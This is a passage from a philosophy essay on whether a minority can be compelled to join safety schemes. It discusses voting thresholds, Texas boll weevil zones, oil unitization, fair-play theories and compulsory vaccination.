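| 9 | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The best rule here requires eight of the ten. If collective decisions could do twice as much damage, every figure for external costs would double and the best rule would require nine. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and lower thresholds for most of what governments do. A collective scheme is worth having only if it would cost this member less than leaving everyone alone. If leaving everyone alone would cost the member 23, a scheme is worth having under a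 rule of seven, eight or nine, but not under a rule of six or ten.

This account is less useful to the majority than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* adds that if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort, a rational person would always want everyone's consent. The reason for accepting less is therefore the time and effort that bargaining takes, not that a majority's consent can stand in for the minority's. Second, Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose the voting rule unanimously, before anyone can predict which side they will usually be on. Someone who has accepted such a rule and then loses a vote has in a sense consented to the result, but the same is not true of an honest holdout who never accepted any voting rule and already knows that the scheme is worthless to it. Buchanan and Tullock themselves say that their analysis has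 little relevance to a society split into lasting groups, one of which has the upper hand from the start.

*Simple Majority Voting* also identifies the problem that Grill would later illustrate with his soldiers, which is that a vote on a single issue gives someone passionately opposed no more weight than someone mildly in favour. Its remedy is to let people trade votes. The 19 percent in Sparta could offer to support something the others wanted in return for keeping the courtyard. But trading can also hurt a minority. In a township of 100 farmers who all pay for road repairs, 51 could agree to repair only their own roads while the other 49 help pay. And voters can hardly trade at all in a referendum with a secret ballot, because nobody can check whether the others voted as agreed.

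### Cotton growers and the boll weevil

Several American laws bind a minority after this kind of vote. The boll weevil, an insect that feeds on cotton, cost Texas growers an estimated $20 million a year in lost crops in the early 1990s. The weevil moves from field to field, so treating only some fields is unlikely to get rid of it. A 1993 Texas law let the growers in an area vote to create an eradication zone, in which every grower would have to pay for the work.

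Under Section 74.114 of the Texas Agriculture Code, a zone is now approved if at least two-thirds of those voting support it, or if its supporters farm more than half of the zone's cotton acreage. The original test was much the same. Either count is enough, so ten big growers with 5.1 percent of the land each could bind 90 others, and 67 small growers could bind 33 who farmed most of the land. Counting acres somewhat resembles weighting votes by what people stand to gain or lose, which Grill notes two other philosophers defended in 2008 for decisions in general. But acreage is a poor measure of how much a charge hurts, because a grower with few acres may be close to bankruptcy.

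Growers in nine South Texas counties approved a weevil eradication zone in April 1994, and in October they approved charges of $18 an acre for irrigated land and $12 for the rest. They voted to end the programme in January 1996, after a 1995 crop that one judge called disastrous and blamed on the eradication work. But the foundation that ran the programme had borrowed $9 million, and it kept billing growers to repay the money. Under the 1993 law, growers who were more than ten days late in paying had to destroy their cotton, even if it had no weevils.

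Growers from this zone and another sued, and in 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck the law down in *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen* because the legislature had given too much power to a private body. The court did not object to a majority binding a minority. It thought it reasonable to leave the choice to the growers, who knew the problem best. It also rejected the complaint that some growers had to pay although their own fields were clean, because eradication had to cover a wide area to work.

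To decide this, the court drew up eight factors for judging whether a legislature may hand public power to a private group. One was whether the people affected had an adequate say. This factor favored the law, since growers had voted on the zone and the charges, though not on the debt. Most of the others counted against it, and one concurring judge called the foundation "little more than a posse". No state agency could review how much the foundation charged or borrowed, and the law gave it almost no standards for its decisions. Its board members were growers with a financial interest in the outcome, and it applied its own rules to individual farms.

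According to *Delegations to Private Entities*, a Texas law journal article, the legislature quickly amended the law to keep the programme going. The state's agriculture commissioner now conducts the votes and, under section 74.113, proposes the charge. The threshold hardly changed, and lawmakers did not make it easy for growers to change their minds. If a referendum fails, the commissioner can hold another after a year. But since September 2005, each zone has been allowed only one more referendum on whether to continue. After that, growers who want to leave must petition for a vote. In the version of the law that the court considered, a petition needed the support of 40 percent of the zone's growers.

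### Oil fields and carbon storage

People who own land above the same oil reservoir have a similar problem. In a report on model legislation, IOGCC (1999), the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, a body of oil-producing states, says that ordinary production generally recovers 10 to 30 percent of the oil and gas in a reservoir. To recover more, an operator may inject gas or water to push the oil towards particular wells, which moves it across property lines. Most oil states therefore allow a regulator to combine all the owners into one unit that shares costs and revenue, once enough of them have ratified the plan.

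Section 52-287.5 of Oklahoma's statutes requires approval from leaseholders of at least 63 percent of the unit's area and from owners of at least 63 percent of the basic royalty interest. Unlike Texas cotton growers, supporters must pass both tests, so neither the companies that drill nor the people who collect royalties can outvote the other.

Other states have set very different thresholds. As of June 2000, according to IOGCC, the most common was 75 percent. Colorado, Montana and Wyoming required 80 percent, New York 60, and Illinois 51 for projects that inject water. Alaska, Indiana, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Virginia required no ratification. Texas had no compulsory law, so an oil unit there needed the agreement of every owner, as *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* (2003) reports. IOGCC listed North Dakota at 70 percent, but section 38-08-09.5 of the state's code now requires just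 over 55.

The IOGCC subcommittee that compiled the list wanted thresholds low enough not to obstruct new units, partly because royalty owners are often numerous and hard to find. Buchanan and Tullock would predict this reasoning. The subcommittee did not try to derive a figure from the owners' rights. An owner who can't be found can't ratify a plan, so these laws treat silence as refusal, whereas the Texas cotton referendums count only the votes cast.

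Oil owners who refuse have other protections that probably matter more to them than the percentage of owners who must consent. Under IOGCC's model law, a regulator must first find that the unit would recover more oil or gas and that the cost would not exceed the value of what it recovered. The division of the proceeds must be just and reasonable, and owners without cash can pay their share of the costs out of later production. With these protections, most dissenters will end up richer. Some may be holding out for a bigger share, and few are likely to resemble the honest holdouts in the river scheme, who get nothing back.

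Storing carbon dioxide underground is a harder case because there is no oil to share. North Dakota let 60 percent of the affected landowners bind the other 40 percent to a storage project until a state district court ruled this unconstitutional on 2 December 2025, according to AgManager.info's *North Dakota CO₂ Storage Law Struck Down* (2026). After an earlier ruling more favourable to the state, its attorney general had stressed in *Court Dismisses Challenges to North Dakota's Pore Space Statutes* that owners' land could be pooled only with the support of a supermajority. But the landowners' complaint, as the court summarised it in *Northwest Landowners Association v. State*, was that the state allowed companies to use their property without first paying just compensation, which a supermajority's consent does not address.

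### Creditors who vote and bondholders who cannot be outvoted

Under section 1126 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, creditors vote in classes on a bankrupt company's plan to pay them less than it owes. A class accepts the plan if its supporters make up more than half of the voters and hold at least two-thirds of the money owed to those who vote. If the court confirms the plan, it binds everyone in the class. The court may disregard votes cast in bad faith, a rough legal counterpart to Grill's idea of looking at people's motives. Section 1129 also requires that dissenters each receive at least as much as they would have if the company had been liquidated.

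Outside bankruptcy, Section 316(b) of the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 protects each bondholder's right to receive principal and interest when they fall due. The Act covers most bonds that companies sell to the American public. Other holders cannot vote this right away, although holders of 75 percent of the debt have a limited power to postpone interest. One bondholder can therefore demand full payment while the others accept less to keep the company in business.

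The same investor, holding the same bond, may thus have a veto one month and be bound by a two-thirds majority the next. In between, the company has asked for protection from its debts, a court has begun supervising the bargain, and every creditor has gained a guaranteed minimum. The vote still matters, but it would be strange to read these laws as if the size of the majority alone justified binding the investor.

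### Why 70 percent and not 69

If consent by a large enough fraction could justify compulsion, something should change morally when a group reaches that fraction, but it is difficult to say what. Grill uses 70 percent for his gamblers and 80 percent for his soldiers only as illustrations. Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer 51 percent to 49, and thought only unanimity stood out from the other rules. The oil states settled on thresholds from zero to 80 percent for much the same problem.

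A defender can reply that many reasonable rules draw an arbitrary line. A voting age has to be set somewhere, even though people don't become wise overnight at 18. This is a good reply for a group whose members have already agreed to decide by vote and only need to know when a vote has passed. It doesn't justify compelling the honest holdout in the river scheme, who loses 4 whether seven or nine of the others want it. More supporters mean a larger total gain, but Schmidtz's objection was that a gain to other people doesn't justify using the holdout to get it.

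The number of people who consent may be more useful as evidence. If most people in the dissenter's position accept the terms, the terms are probably not ruinous, and a regulator who cannot see inside every plant or farm may learn a lot from how the owners vote. This could explain why bankruptcy law groups similar claims together before it counts votes. It also explains what went wrong in Sparta, where the majority's votes were no evidence about the minority's afternoons. But such evidence can mislead. A safety doubter may be right when nearly everyone else is wrong, and an honest holdout may object while knowing that the terms suit other people.

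### Who belongs to the group

The fraction who consent also depends on who is counted, so whoever draws the boundary can often decide the result. Suppose two neighbouring cotton districts have 100 growers each, and 90 growers favour eradication in the first and 50 in the second. If the districts vote separately under a two-thirds rule, only the first joins. If they vote as one zone, 140 of the 200 growers are in favour, which is 70 percent, and both districts have to join. In Texas, a growers' organisation drew the original zones. The legislature later provided for some zones to be set by statute, but this doesn't settle who should draw them.

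Some laws limit this kind of manoeuvre. Section 52-287.4 of Oklahoma's statutes restricts an oil unit to the part of a single reservoir that drilling has shown to be productive, so geology largely determines who votes. Under IOGCC's model law, nobody can add land to an existing unit without the approval of a set percentage of the owners in the added area. A similar rule would have protected the reluctant cotton district. However, dissenters can always ask for a smaller area, and an owner whose own land counted as a separate area would have a veto again.

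Grill assumes that the policy-maker already knows who belongs to the group. He includes everybody whom the policy restricts, however slightly, because on a liberal view every restriction needs a justification. He adds that giving barely affected people less weight is much the same as treating them as only partly members. That may be true, but somebody still has to decide who gets no weight at all.

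If, as Locke held, a majority can decide only for people who have already joined, its difficulty is worse, because the two holdouts can reasonably ask when they became members. They and the eight operators are a group of ten because somebody chose to count everyone with a plant on the river. Had the eight counted only themselves, they would have been unanimous but would have had no authority over anyone else.

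Boundaries can also leave out people with a great deal at stake. Only cotton growers vote on eradication zones, although the spraying affects other residents. Texas law relies on the commissioner's rules to protect those residents, along with livestock, wildlife and honeybees. But including everyone affected may be no better. Suppose that all ten operators oppose the scheme and the 1,000 people who live downstream all want it, so that 99 percent of the whole group is in favour. Grill's test of self-interest doesn't exclude the people downstream, because they want the scheme for their own sake, although almost everything they have agreed to is a burden on the operators. If their safety is a good reason to compel the operators, it would be just as good a reason if none of them had voted.

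## Fair shares and majority decisions as grounds for compulsion

Even if nobody else can consent on a dissenter's behalf, the dissenter may have a duty to comply for another reason. According to the principle of fair play, people who benefit from other people's sacrifices owe a share of the burden. According to many theories of democracy, a fair vote creates duties for everyone who had an equal say in it, including those who lost.

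### Fair play

*The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) credits H.L.A. Hart with the first concise statement of the principle, in 1955. Hart wrote that when people restrict their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, those who have obeyed have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Course notes from Pomona College explain why this might appeal to a liberal. Those who obey have given up some freedom to produce something that everyone can enjoy, and requiring the same of the others makes everyone's freedom equal again.

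In 1964 John Rawls gave a fuller version, in which a person has a duty to cooperate under the following conditions.

1. The scheme is just and benefits the people in it.
2. It produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
3. Cooperating requires some sacrifice or loss of liberty.
4. Someone who does not cooperate can still share the benefits if the others do.
5. The person has accepted those benefits.

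The river scheme does not meet the second condition, because eight operators can run it without the other two. Simmons thinks the condition is unnecessary. He imagines a community that bans evening lawn-watering to maintain water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. He argues that a member who waters anyway still takes advantage of those who obey. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, disagrees about a similar case, arguing that obeying a wasteful rationing scheme burdens people and benefits nobody. Arneson's view seems better for safety regimes, where it would excuse an operator from filing reports that nobody reads. It would not excuse the two operators on the river, because their precautions would be worth 1 to each of the others.

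Robert Nozick rejected the whole principle in 1974. In his example, some neighbours set up a public-address system and assign each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have enjoyed the occasional song through an open window, but when your turn comes, you would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thought you had no obligation to take your turn. He added that the principle should at least require that each person gain more than they give up, and he doubted that someone who barely gained should have to do as much as people who loved the broadcasts.

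Simmons replies to the last point that a fair share need not be equal. Someone who hardly listens might owe an hour of broadcasting, while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half. Shares of this kind would turn some honest holdouts into willing members. Suppose that two of the ten operators get only 0.3, instead of 1, from each operator that joins. If all ten join, these two get 3 each, which is less than the cost of 4. The other eight get 10 each, so the total benefit is 86 and the total cost is 40. If each pays in proportion to its benefit, the two pay about 1.4 each and gain 1.6, while the eight pay about 4.7 each and gain 5.3. Whenever a scheme's total benefit exceeds its total cost, proportionate shares leave everyone who benefits at all better off.

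In an 1896 work discussed in Patten's *Public Good Fairness*, the economist Knut Wicksell similarly wanted the taxes for most public goods set so that every individual gained on balance. But an operator could then lower its share by claiming to benefit less. Some burdens, such as undergoing an inspection, are also hard to divide, though the other members could pay part of the bill. And proportionate shares give no grounds for making an operator contribute if it gets no benefit, because its share would be zero.

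Simmons's main reply to Nozick is that people owe nothing for benefits they have merely received, only for benefits they have accepted. To accept a benefit, they must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. In one of his examples, a neighbourhood votes to dig a well. Jones votes against it, refuses to contribute, and then fetches water from it every night. He never consented, but he has accepted the benefit and owes a share of the cost.

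Most safety schemes are more like pollution control, whose benefits people can avoid only by moving away, than like a well. Simmons calls such benefits "open". On his account, people accept an open benefit only if they know that a cooperative scheme produces it, do not regard it as forced on them, and think it worth what they must contribute.

Simmons tests this on a scheme in which residents tidy their neighbourhood at weekends. Willie, a tenant, likes a neat neighbourhood but would rather have an ugly one than give up his free time. The neighbours call him a free rider. Simmons compares him with Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood all week and enjoys its neatness about as much. Simmons thinks it would be laughable to make Sam weed the flowerbeds, and he finds no important difference between the two men. He concludes that Willie is an honest holdout who owes nothing, even though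 he benefits.

This protects honest holdouts, but it also excuses many other people. Someone who has never wondered why the river is clean owes nothing for it, and neither does someone who values the clean river but resents having had no choice about it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls himself stopped using fair play to explain why citizens in general must obey the law.

### Goods that everyone needs

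Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, points out that Nozick's examples all involve goods of little value. He argues that people can be obliged to do their share in providing a good they never chose to accept, if everybody needs it for an acceptable life, its benefits to the community clearly outweigh its burdens, and the scheme distributes both fairly. His examples include physical security and protection from a hostile environment. In one of his cases, car exhaust has made the air so bad that people with lung conditions struggle to breathe, and everyone else soon will. The inhabitants restrict driving and require cleaner cars. A driver who ignores the rules while enough others comply is a free rider, whether or not he ever agreed to them.

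Klosko holds that a person owes nothing for a good if nobody can show that it benefits them enough. Such people are hard to identify, since anyone can claim to be one of them. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014), Klosko develops a test from the case of Beth, who will die without a kidney transplant. If she refuses the kidney and doctors sedate her and transplant it anyway, she owes nothing to the donors' scheme, unless she refused only because she knew the doctors would ignore her. In that case, she owes a share like any other member.

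Someone who refuses an organ normally loses something by it and so probably means it, but someone who refuses clean air loses nothing, because the air arrives anyway. Klosko therefore asks those who reject such a good to explain how they would manage if refusing it meant going without. A pacifist who would sincerely accept the consequences of having no army could pass this test. On the river, an operator that draws no water and has nothing downstream to lose could also pass, while one that depends on the river for cooling probably could not. Klosko treats failure as strong evidence of insincerity, not as proof. The test is a sensible way to expose free riders, but it favours people who are good at explaining themselves.

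Klosko also tries to extend the duty to goods that people could do without. A group that provides only street-sweeping cannot demand contributions from everyone. But if a government already provides security, he argues, someone who objects to street-sweeping must show that adding it makes the whole package unfair or no longer beneficial. This would often defeat an honest holdout. Someone who gains 20 from the rest of what a government does could lose 4 on each of four useless schemes and still gain 4 overall. The holdout could argue that the package had become unfair, but it seems wrong that people should lose their complaint about one scheme because they benefit from others.

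### Enforcing a fair share

Arneson defends compulsion more directly. He describes a valley whose farmers take turns watching for bandits. The watch protects every farmer, so nobody can accept or decline it, and he thinks it is irrelevant whether they accepted. He limits the principle to goods that the organisers cannot withhold from people who don't pay, and to cases where they cannot negotiate with everyone in advance. If the organisers could have asked for payment first but didn't, he treats the benefit as a gift. Arneson thinks such negotiation is usually impractical for public goods, but ten operators on one river could at least try it.

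The philosopher David Estlund objects that people who merely benefit have not taken anything, and so are not taking advantage of anyone. Arneson replies that if a robbery nearby sent money flying out of a cash register into your lap, you would be wrong to keep it. The comparison is not very close, because a farmer cannot return a night's protection as you could return the money. Arneson argues more convincingly that farmers who do not take a turn burden the rest, who have to stand watch more often.

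Arneson sees no special difficulty in using force, because he thinks any moral obligation may in principle be enforced. Many people would disagree. It is wrong to break a promise to visit a friend, but hardly anyone wants the police to enforce such promises. Arneson does insist that penalties be proportionate to the stakes and to the offender's blameworthiness, which would rule out harsh penalties for minor lapses.

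Arneson also concedes to honest holdouts that fair play does not justify making someone pay for a good that is not worth its cost to them. The test is what the good is actually worth to that person, not what they believe it is worth. Someone with "weird views" who fails to see the value of national defence is therefore a free rider in Arneson's sense, though perhaps a blameless one.

The table shows which dissenters would owe a share in a fair scheme that is already running and whose benefits nobody can avoid. Klosko's column assumes that the scheme provides something essential.

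| | Hart | Simmons | Klosko | Arneson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | Yes | Yes, if aware of the scheme | Yes | Yes |
| Person who was waiting for others to join | Yes | Yes, if aware of the scheme | Yes | Yes |
| Honest holdout | If they benefit at all | No | Unless they can do without the good | Only if wrong about its worth |
| Safety doubter | If the scheme works | No | Unless the scheme is unlikely to work | If the scheme works |
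| Objector on principle | Yes | Not if they feel forced | Yes | Yes |

Honest holdouts are the hard case for fair play because it treats a contribution as a return for a benefit received. Hart's version would make people contribute more than the benefit is worth to them, which Nozick found absurd. The later versions avoid this, but they can justify compelling an honest holdout only if the holdout has misjudged their own good. That may be true of someone who sees no value in breathable air, but it is much less plausible for an operator that has studied the river scheme and concluded that it has nothing to gain. Mill also thought that other people were badly placed to judge what is good for someone.

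Patten offers a way to justify compelling honest holdouts without claiming that they benefit. Some people's idea of a good life depends on goods that only a group can provide, and these people are at a disadvantage if the group must rely on voluntary contributions. Patten argues that fairness to them sometimes justifies funding such goods through general taxation, even if not everyone values the goods. His argument seems strongest where holdouts get similar help with their own projects. But it concerns taxes, and showing that holdouts must also open their plants to inspectors would take a further argument.

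### The authority of a fair vote

People who agree that everyone owes a fair share may still disagree about what that share is. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, observes that philosophers have paid little attention to how to determine exactly what each person must do. He connects this question with authority, the state's right to substitute its judgment for that of its subjects on certain matters. Democratic theorists argue that a fair vote can confer this right.

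Jeremy Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common decision but disagree in good faith about what it should be. Waldron argues that majority voting respects everyone because it gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with counting everyone's equally, and the losers need not pretend to agree. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), adds that people's judgments about justice are fallible and tend to favour their own interests. Nobody can therefore be sure that another person's idea of equal treatment is fair to them, but everyone can see whether they have an equal say. Christiano argues that someone who loses the vote and disobeys treats their own judgment as superior to everyone else's.

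Neither argument depends on the majority consenting on the minority's behalf, so neither requires a supermajority. A bare majority is enough, because a higher threshold would give extra weight to people who prefer the status quo. This justifies a particular fraction better than group consent could.

The authority of a vote has limits, however. Christiano denies that a majority may take away anyone's equal say or basic liberties, and he thinks its authority is weaker over a minority that always loses. An equal say is also fairest when people have about the same amount at stake. Stakes may be roughly equal over many decisions in the same country, but on the river, compelling the last two operators would leave each of the eight better off by 2 and each honest holdout worse off by 4. The two operators also never joined any body that could vote on their behalf. A legislature that represented all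 ten would have much more authority to impose the scheme than the eight do.

Experiments give some support to majority rule but also show how a majority can abuse it. Glassmann and Sauermann (2011), in *Entscheidungskosten und Gemeinwohleffekte demokratischer Abstimmungsregeln*, found that groups could gain more under majority rule than under unanimity in a public goods game, where players typically decide how much of their own money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Hamman, Weber and Woon, in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, found that electing someone to decide led to full provision of the public good, mainly because groups chose public-spirited leaders and replaced those who failed to deliver. Sometimes, however, a coalition just large enough to win exploited the other players' contributions. These results are probably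 more relevant to free riders than to honest holdouts, since all players in the usual version of the game benefit equally from the fund.

Honest holdouts have some reason to respect a fair vote, because they and the majority may disagree in good faith about whether it is fair to make them contribute. A legislature might decide that it is fair after hearing how the scheme would burden them. But if the majority voted only for what suited it, Waldron's argument is much weaker, because nobody has judged whether the burden is fair.

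### Justifying a rule to each person

Some liberals hold that a coercive law, even one passed by a fair vote, is justified only if each person subject to it has sufficient reason to accept it. This seems to give every dissenter a veto. *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) describes how the philosopher Gerald Gaus tries to avoid that result. In Gaus's example, four people rank four possible laws and the option of having no law.

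| Rank | Alf | Betty | Charlie | Doris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | C | D | B | B |
| 4 | No law | No law | D | No law |
| 5 | D | C | No law | C |

The four people each favour a different law, but all of them prefer both A and B to having no law. Betty and Doris would rather have no law than C, and Alf would rather have no law than D, which rules out C and D. Everyone then has reason to accept a choice between A and B, which the group can make by a vote or some other reasonable procedure. Doris may have to live under B, her third choice, but by her own standards she is still better off than she would be with no law.

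This works well for free riders, and for people who want a different safety rule but think almost any rule would be better than none. It fails once the group includes an honest holdout, someone who ranks no law first and so regards both A and B as worse than no law. If that ranking is reasonable, neither law remains eligible, however many other people want one.

A defender of the scheme could call the holdout unreasonable. In *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, Van Schoelandt considers two common ways of discounting dissenters: imagining that they reason better than they do, and assuming that they hold liberal values. He argues that either can succeed only by abandoning the attempt to justify coercion from the dissenter's own point of view. He is writing about deeply illiberal people who threaten others' basic rights, and an operator that merely gains nothing from a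 scheme is even harder to dismiss. He concludes that coercion can be permissible without this kind of justification, which he thinks matters instead for creating a kind of moral community.

A defender could also combine the scheme with other laws. Nearly everyone prefers some system of property law to none, so if river safety were part of that system, the holdout would have reason to accept the whole. Lister doubts that Gaus can combine policies so freely. He thinks there is a strong case for judging a policy separately if people can clearly rank it separately, though separating policies can also go too far. A safety scheme for one river looks easy to separate from property law.

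Lister expects reasonable people to disagree about which laws are eligible, so he rejects public justification as a test that a law must pass before it has authority. He prefers to apply it to the reasons behind a decision. Lawmakers should rely only on reasons that everyone can reasonably accept, but they may still disagree about how to weigh them. On this view, a majority may overrule the holdout to protect a river, because people with very different values can share that reason. Lawmakers should also count the holdout's costs, which are a reason of the same kind.

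### When the outvoted think the scheme will fail

Someone who doubts that a safety scheme works disagrees with the majority about a fact. A vote can settle what the group will do but not whether the scheme works, though it may be evidence on that question. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. If nine operators each have a 60 percent chance of being right about the scheme, their majority will be right about 73 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 27 percent of the time. If all nine rely on the same consultant, their vote is no more reliable than the consultant.

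An operator can oppose a scheme without being certain that it will fail. Suppose the river scheme either works as planned or does nothing. If all ten operators join, each gains 6 if it works and loses 4 if it doesn't, so the scheme is worth having only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. An operator that puts the chance at 70 percent expects to gain 3, and one that puts it at 30 percent expects to lose 1, so the two may vote on opposite sides even if they want exactly the same thing.

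Fair play does little to settle this dispute. Klosko denies that the citizens of ancient Melos had a duty to join a defence against Athens that was almost bound to fail, or that the men at the Alamo could oblige a dissenter to stay and fight. "Hopeless causes require volunteers," he writes. On his account, a doubter who is right that a scheme has little chance owes nothing. A fair vote, by contrast, can create a duty before anyone knows who is right. If a group must act now and has given the doubters an equal say, the doubters may have to follow a rule that later turns out to be useless.

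But this argument also entitles doubters to a hearing before the vote, with access to the evidence and an answer to their specific objections. A majority that refuses to look at the doubters' evidence can hardly accuse them of putting their own judgment above everyone else's. A hearing matters most when the majority requires something irreversible, such as disclosing a trade secret.

Doubters also have a good claim to a review date, because experience may prove them right. The group should say in advance what results would count as failure, and the scheme should lapse unless members vote to renew it. Otherwise a precaution can continue after the danger has passed, as routine smallpox vaccination did in the United States, and the doubters have to win a new vote to end it. Texas cotton growers, who have only a limited right to further referendums, have much less protection. Ten years without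 an accident may prove very little about a scheme against rare disasters, so such a scheme needs other measures of success, such as the number of faults that inspectors find.

The case for an exemption is weaker, because a group that exempted everyone who doubted a scheme would soon attract insincere doubters. It is strongest for people who believe the required precaution is dangerous, since they would have to help endanger others, as they see it, rather than just waste money on something useless. Often they need only equivalent compliance, which lets them meet the safety standard by other means. For example, an operator that distrusted the group's chosen filter could install another and prove that its discharge was just as clean. If no alternative will do and the doubter still refuses, Arneson's rule about penalties suggests a lighter penalty than a free rider would deserve, because an honest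 mistake is less blameworthy than exploiting other people.

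## Refusal as a risk to other people

A plant that leaks poison into drinking water is a different case from a plant whose owner distrusts the group's filter. Mill's harm principle allows force to stop the leak, whether or not the operator agreed to a scheme, gained from one or had a vote. If refusing to join a safety regime endangers other people in a similar way, honest holdouts can no longer object that the regime is worth nothing to them, because its purpose is to protect others.

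The argument from risk to others does not depend on how many people consent. Suppose ten plants discharge into a river. If one plant's leak endangers the people downstream, the authorities may stop it, even if the other nine leak too and all ten operators have agreed to leave one another alone. If a plant's discharge is harmless, the argument gives no grounds for stopping it, even if everybody else on the river votes to do so.

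Numbers can also matter because some risks depend on how many people take precautions. Vaccination is the main example. Pierik and Verweij (2026) explain in *Précis of Inducing Immunity?* that once enough people are immune, a disease cannot spread through the population, and even unvaccinated people are well protected. This is known as herd immunity. On a count-sensitive view of group consent, the case for compelling the rest is stronger when 95 percent favour a scheme than when 80 percent do. Herd immunity has the opposite effect, because people who refuse a vaccine endanger others less when 95 percent are immune than when 80 percent are, which weakens the case for compelling them.

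### A five-dollar fine

The best-known legal decision on compulsory vaccination is the US Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Massachusetts law let a town's board of health require vaccination when it thought this necessary for public health or safety. The board had to offer the vaccine free, and adults who refused had to pay five dollars. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, the city's board ordered vaccination for everyone not successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused. He said that a childhood vaccination had caused him long and extreme suffering, and that his son had also reacted badly. The trial court excluded his evidence, and a jury convicted him. The court fined him five dollars and ordered him held until he paid.

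The Supreme Court upheld Jacobson's conviction, with two of the nine justices dissenting. It held that a community may defend itself against an epidemic, just as a person may act in self-defence. It also said that a minority protected by local government should not be able to "dominate the majority", and that the state may draft a man into the army whatever his convictions. Only the appeal to self-defence fits the harm principle. A man who stays out of the army doesn't threaten his neighbours, so the draft is an example of making people contribute. Jacobson wasn't dominating anyone in the ordinary sense either, since the rest of Cambridge could still be vaccinated. The court did not estimate how much danger he himself posed.

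Jacobson also doubted that vaccination was safe. He offered to prove that it quite often caused lasting injury and occasionally death, and that nobody could tell in advance whom it would hurt. The court replied that choosing between medical theories was up to the legislature, not a jury. That seems reasonable when most doctors agree. But the court also quoted a New York judgment that went much further, holding that whatever people believe is for the common welfare must be accepted as promoting it, "whether it does in fact or not". On that reasoning, the majority's belief that refusal is dangerous is enough to justify compulsion, even if the belief is false. If the smallpox vaccine had not worked, Jacobson would have been no more dangerous than his vaccinated neighbours.

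The decision had limits. The court relied on the fact that smallpox was present and increasing in Cambridge. It said that judges could strike down a health law with "no real or substantial relation" to public health, and could step in if officials applied a valid law in an arbitrary or oppressive way. It also refused to read the law as covering adults whose health made vaccination dangerous, saying that to vaccinate them would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree". Jacobson had not shown that he was unfit for vaccination when he refused.

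In Jacobson v. Massachusetts, the Supreme Court upheld a small fine for refusing vaccination during an epidemic, though some of its language is broader. Jacobson's own lawyers told the court that no state vaccinated people by force, and an adult in Cambridge could apparently pay the five dollars and stay unvaccinated.

### Clean hands

A court can appeal to public necessity, but libertarians need an argument that starts from individual rights. They generally accept force only to stop people from wrongly harming others, and one unvaccinated person may never harm anyone. According to *How Mandatory Can We Make Vaccination?* (2022), Jessica Flanigan replies that the state may forbid refusing a vaccine for the same reason it may forbid firing a gun into the air in celebration: both expose innocent bystanders to undue risk. The comparison works if a single refusal creates a substantial risk. But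 a falling bullet is dangerous whatever other people do, while an unvaccinated person surrounded by vaccinated people is unlikely to infect anybody.

In 2016 the libertarian Jason Brennan offered an argument that does not depend on any single refusal being dangerous. His main example, which Charlie Blunden retells in *Getting libertarians on board with mandatory vaccination* (2018), involves ten sharpshooters about to shoot an innocent child. They will all fire at once, and each bullet is enough to kill. They invite you to fire an eleventh. The child will die whatever you do, but it would still be wrong to join in, and other people could rightly use force to stop you.

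Brennan explains this with what he calls the clean hands principle. People have a duty, which others may sometimes enforce, not to take part in a collectively harmful activity, even if each person's part is negligible. He extends the duty to activities that collectively impose an unacceptable risk. If refusing vaccines is such an activity, the state may make each refuser stop taking part, which they can do only by being vaccinated.

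Blunden's longer reply, *Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018), points out that the example is flawed because each sharpshooter's bullet is enough to kill the child, while no single refusal is enough to cause an outbreak. A libertarian can therefore condemn the eleventh shooter under a simpler rule that forbids any act sufficient to cause harm, and this rule does not forbid refusing a vaccine.

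Blunden suggests a closer comparison, in which many people enjoy sending small parcels of code to other people's websites. Nobody organises them or wants to do damage, and one parcel has no effect, but a site that receives enough of them may break down. If it is wrong to send another parcel to a site that has already received that many, the clean hands principle seems to explain why. The principle gives no reason to stop people sending parcels to a site that has received only a few, because those senders impose no risk even as a group. Blunden concludes that the state may compel vaccination only when immunity is too low, and must stop once immunity has recovered.

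Blunden is less clear about how low immunity has to be. In one place he would allow compulsion when immunity is approaching the level needed for herd immunity, and in another only when it has fallen below that level. Allowing it earlier seems better, since vaccinating a population takes time and an outbreak could start in the meantime. For measles, the level is 95 percent. In 2015, 91.9 percent of American infants had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, so either version would have allowed the United States to make it compulsory.

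A rule of this kind would not justify vaccinating everybody. Suppose that 93 percent of a population is immune and 95 percent needs to be. Vaccinating two of every seven people who lack immunity would be enough, and the risk argument would give no reason to compel the other five. A lottery could select the two, but those chosen might fairly ask why the others should get the same protection without being vaccinated. Any answer would have to rest on the principle of fair play.

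### One more refusal

A single refusal matters little, and its effect can be calculated in a simple example. A city has a million people, a vaccine that works perfectly, and a disease that each infected person would pass to four others if nobody were immune. If 95 percent are immune, each case infects an average of 0.2 others (5 percent of four). This average is called *R*. Outbreaks stay small as long as *R* is below 1, which requires more than 75 percent to be immune. A first case then leads to *R* + *R*² + *R*³ and so on, or *R*/(1 − *R*) later cases in total.

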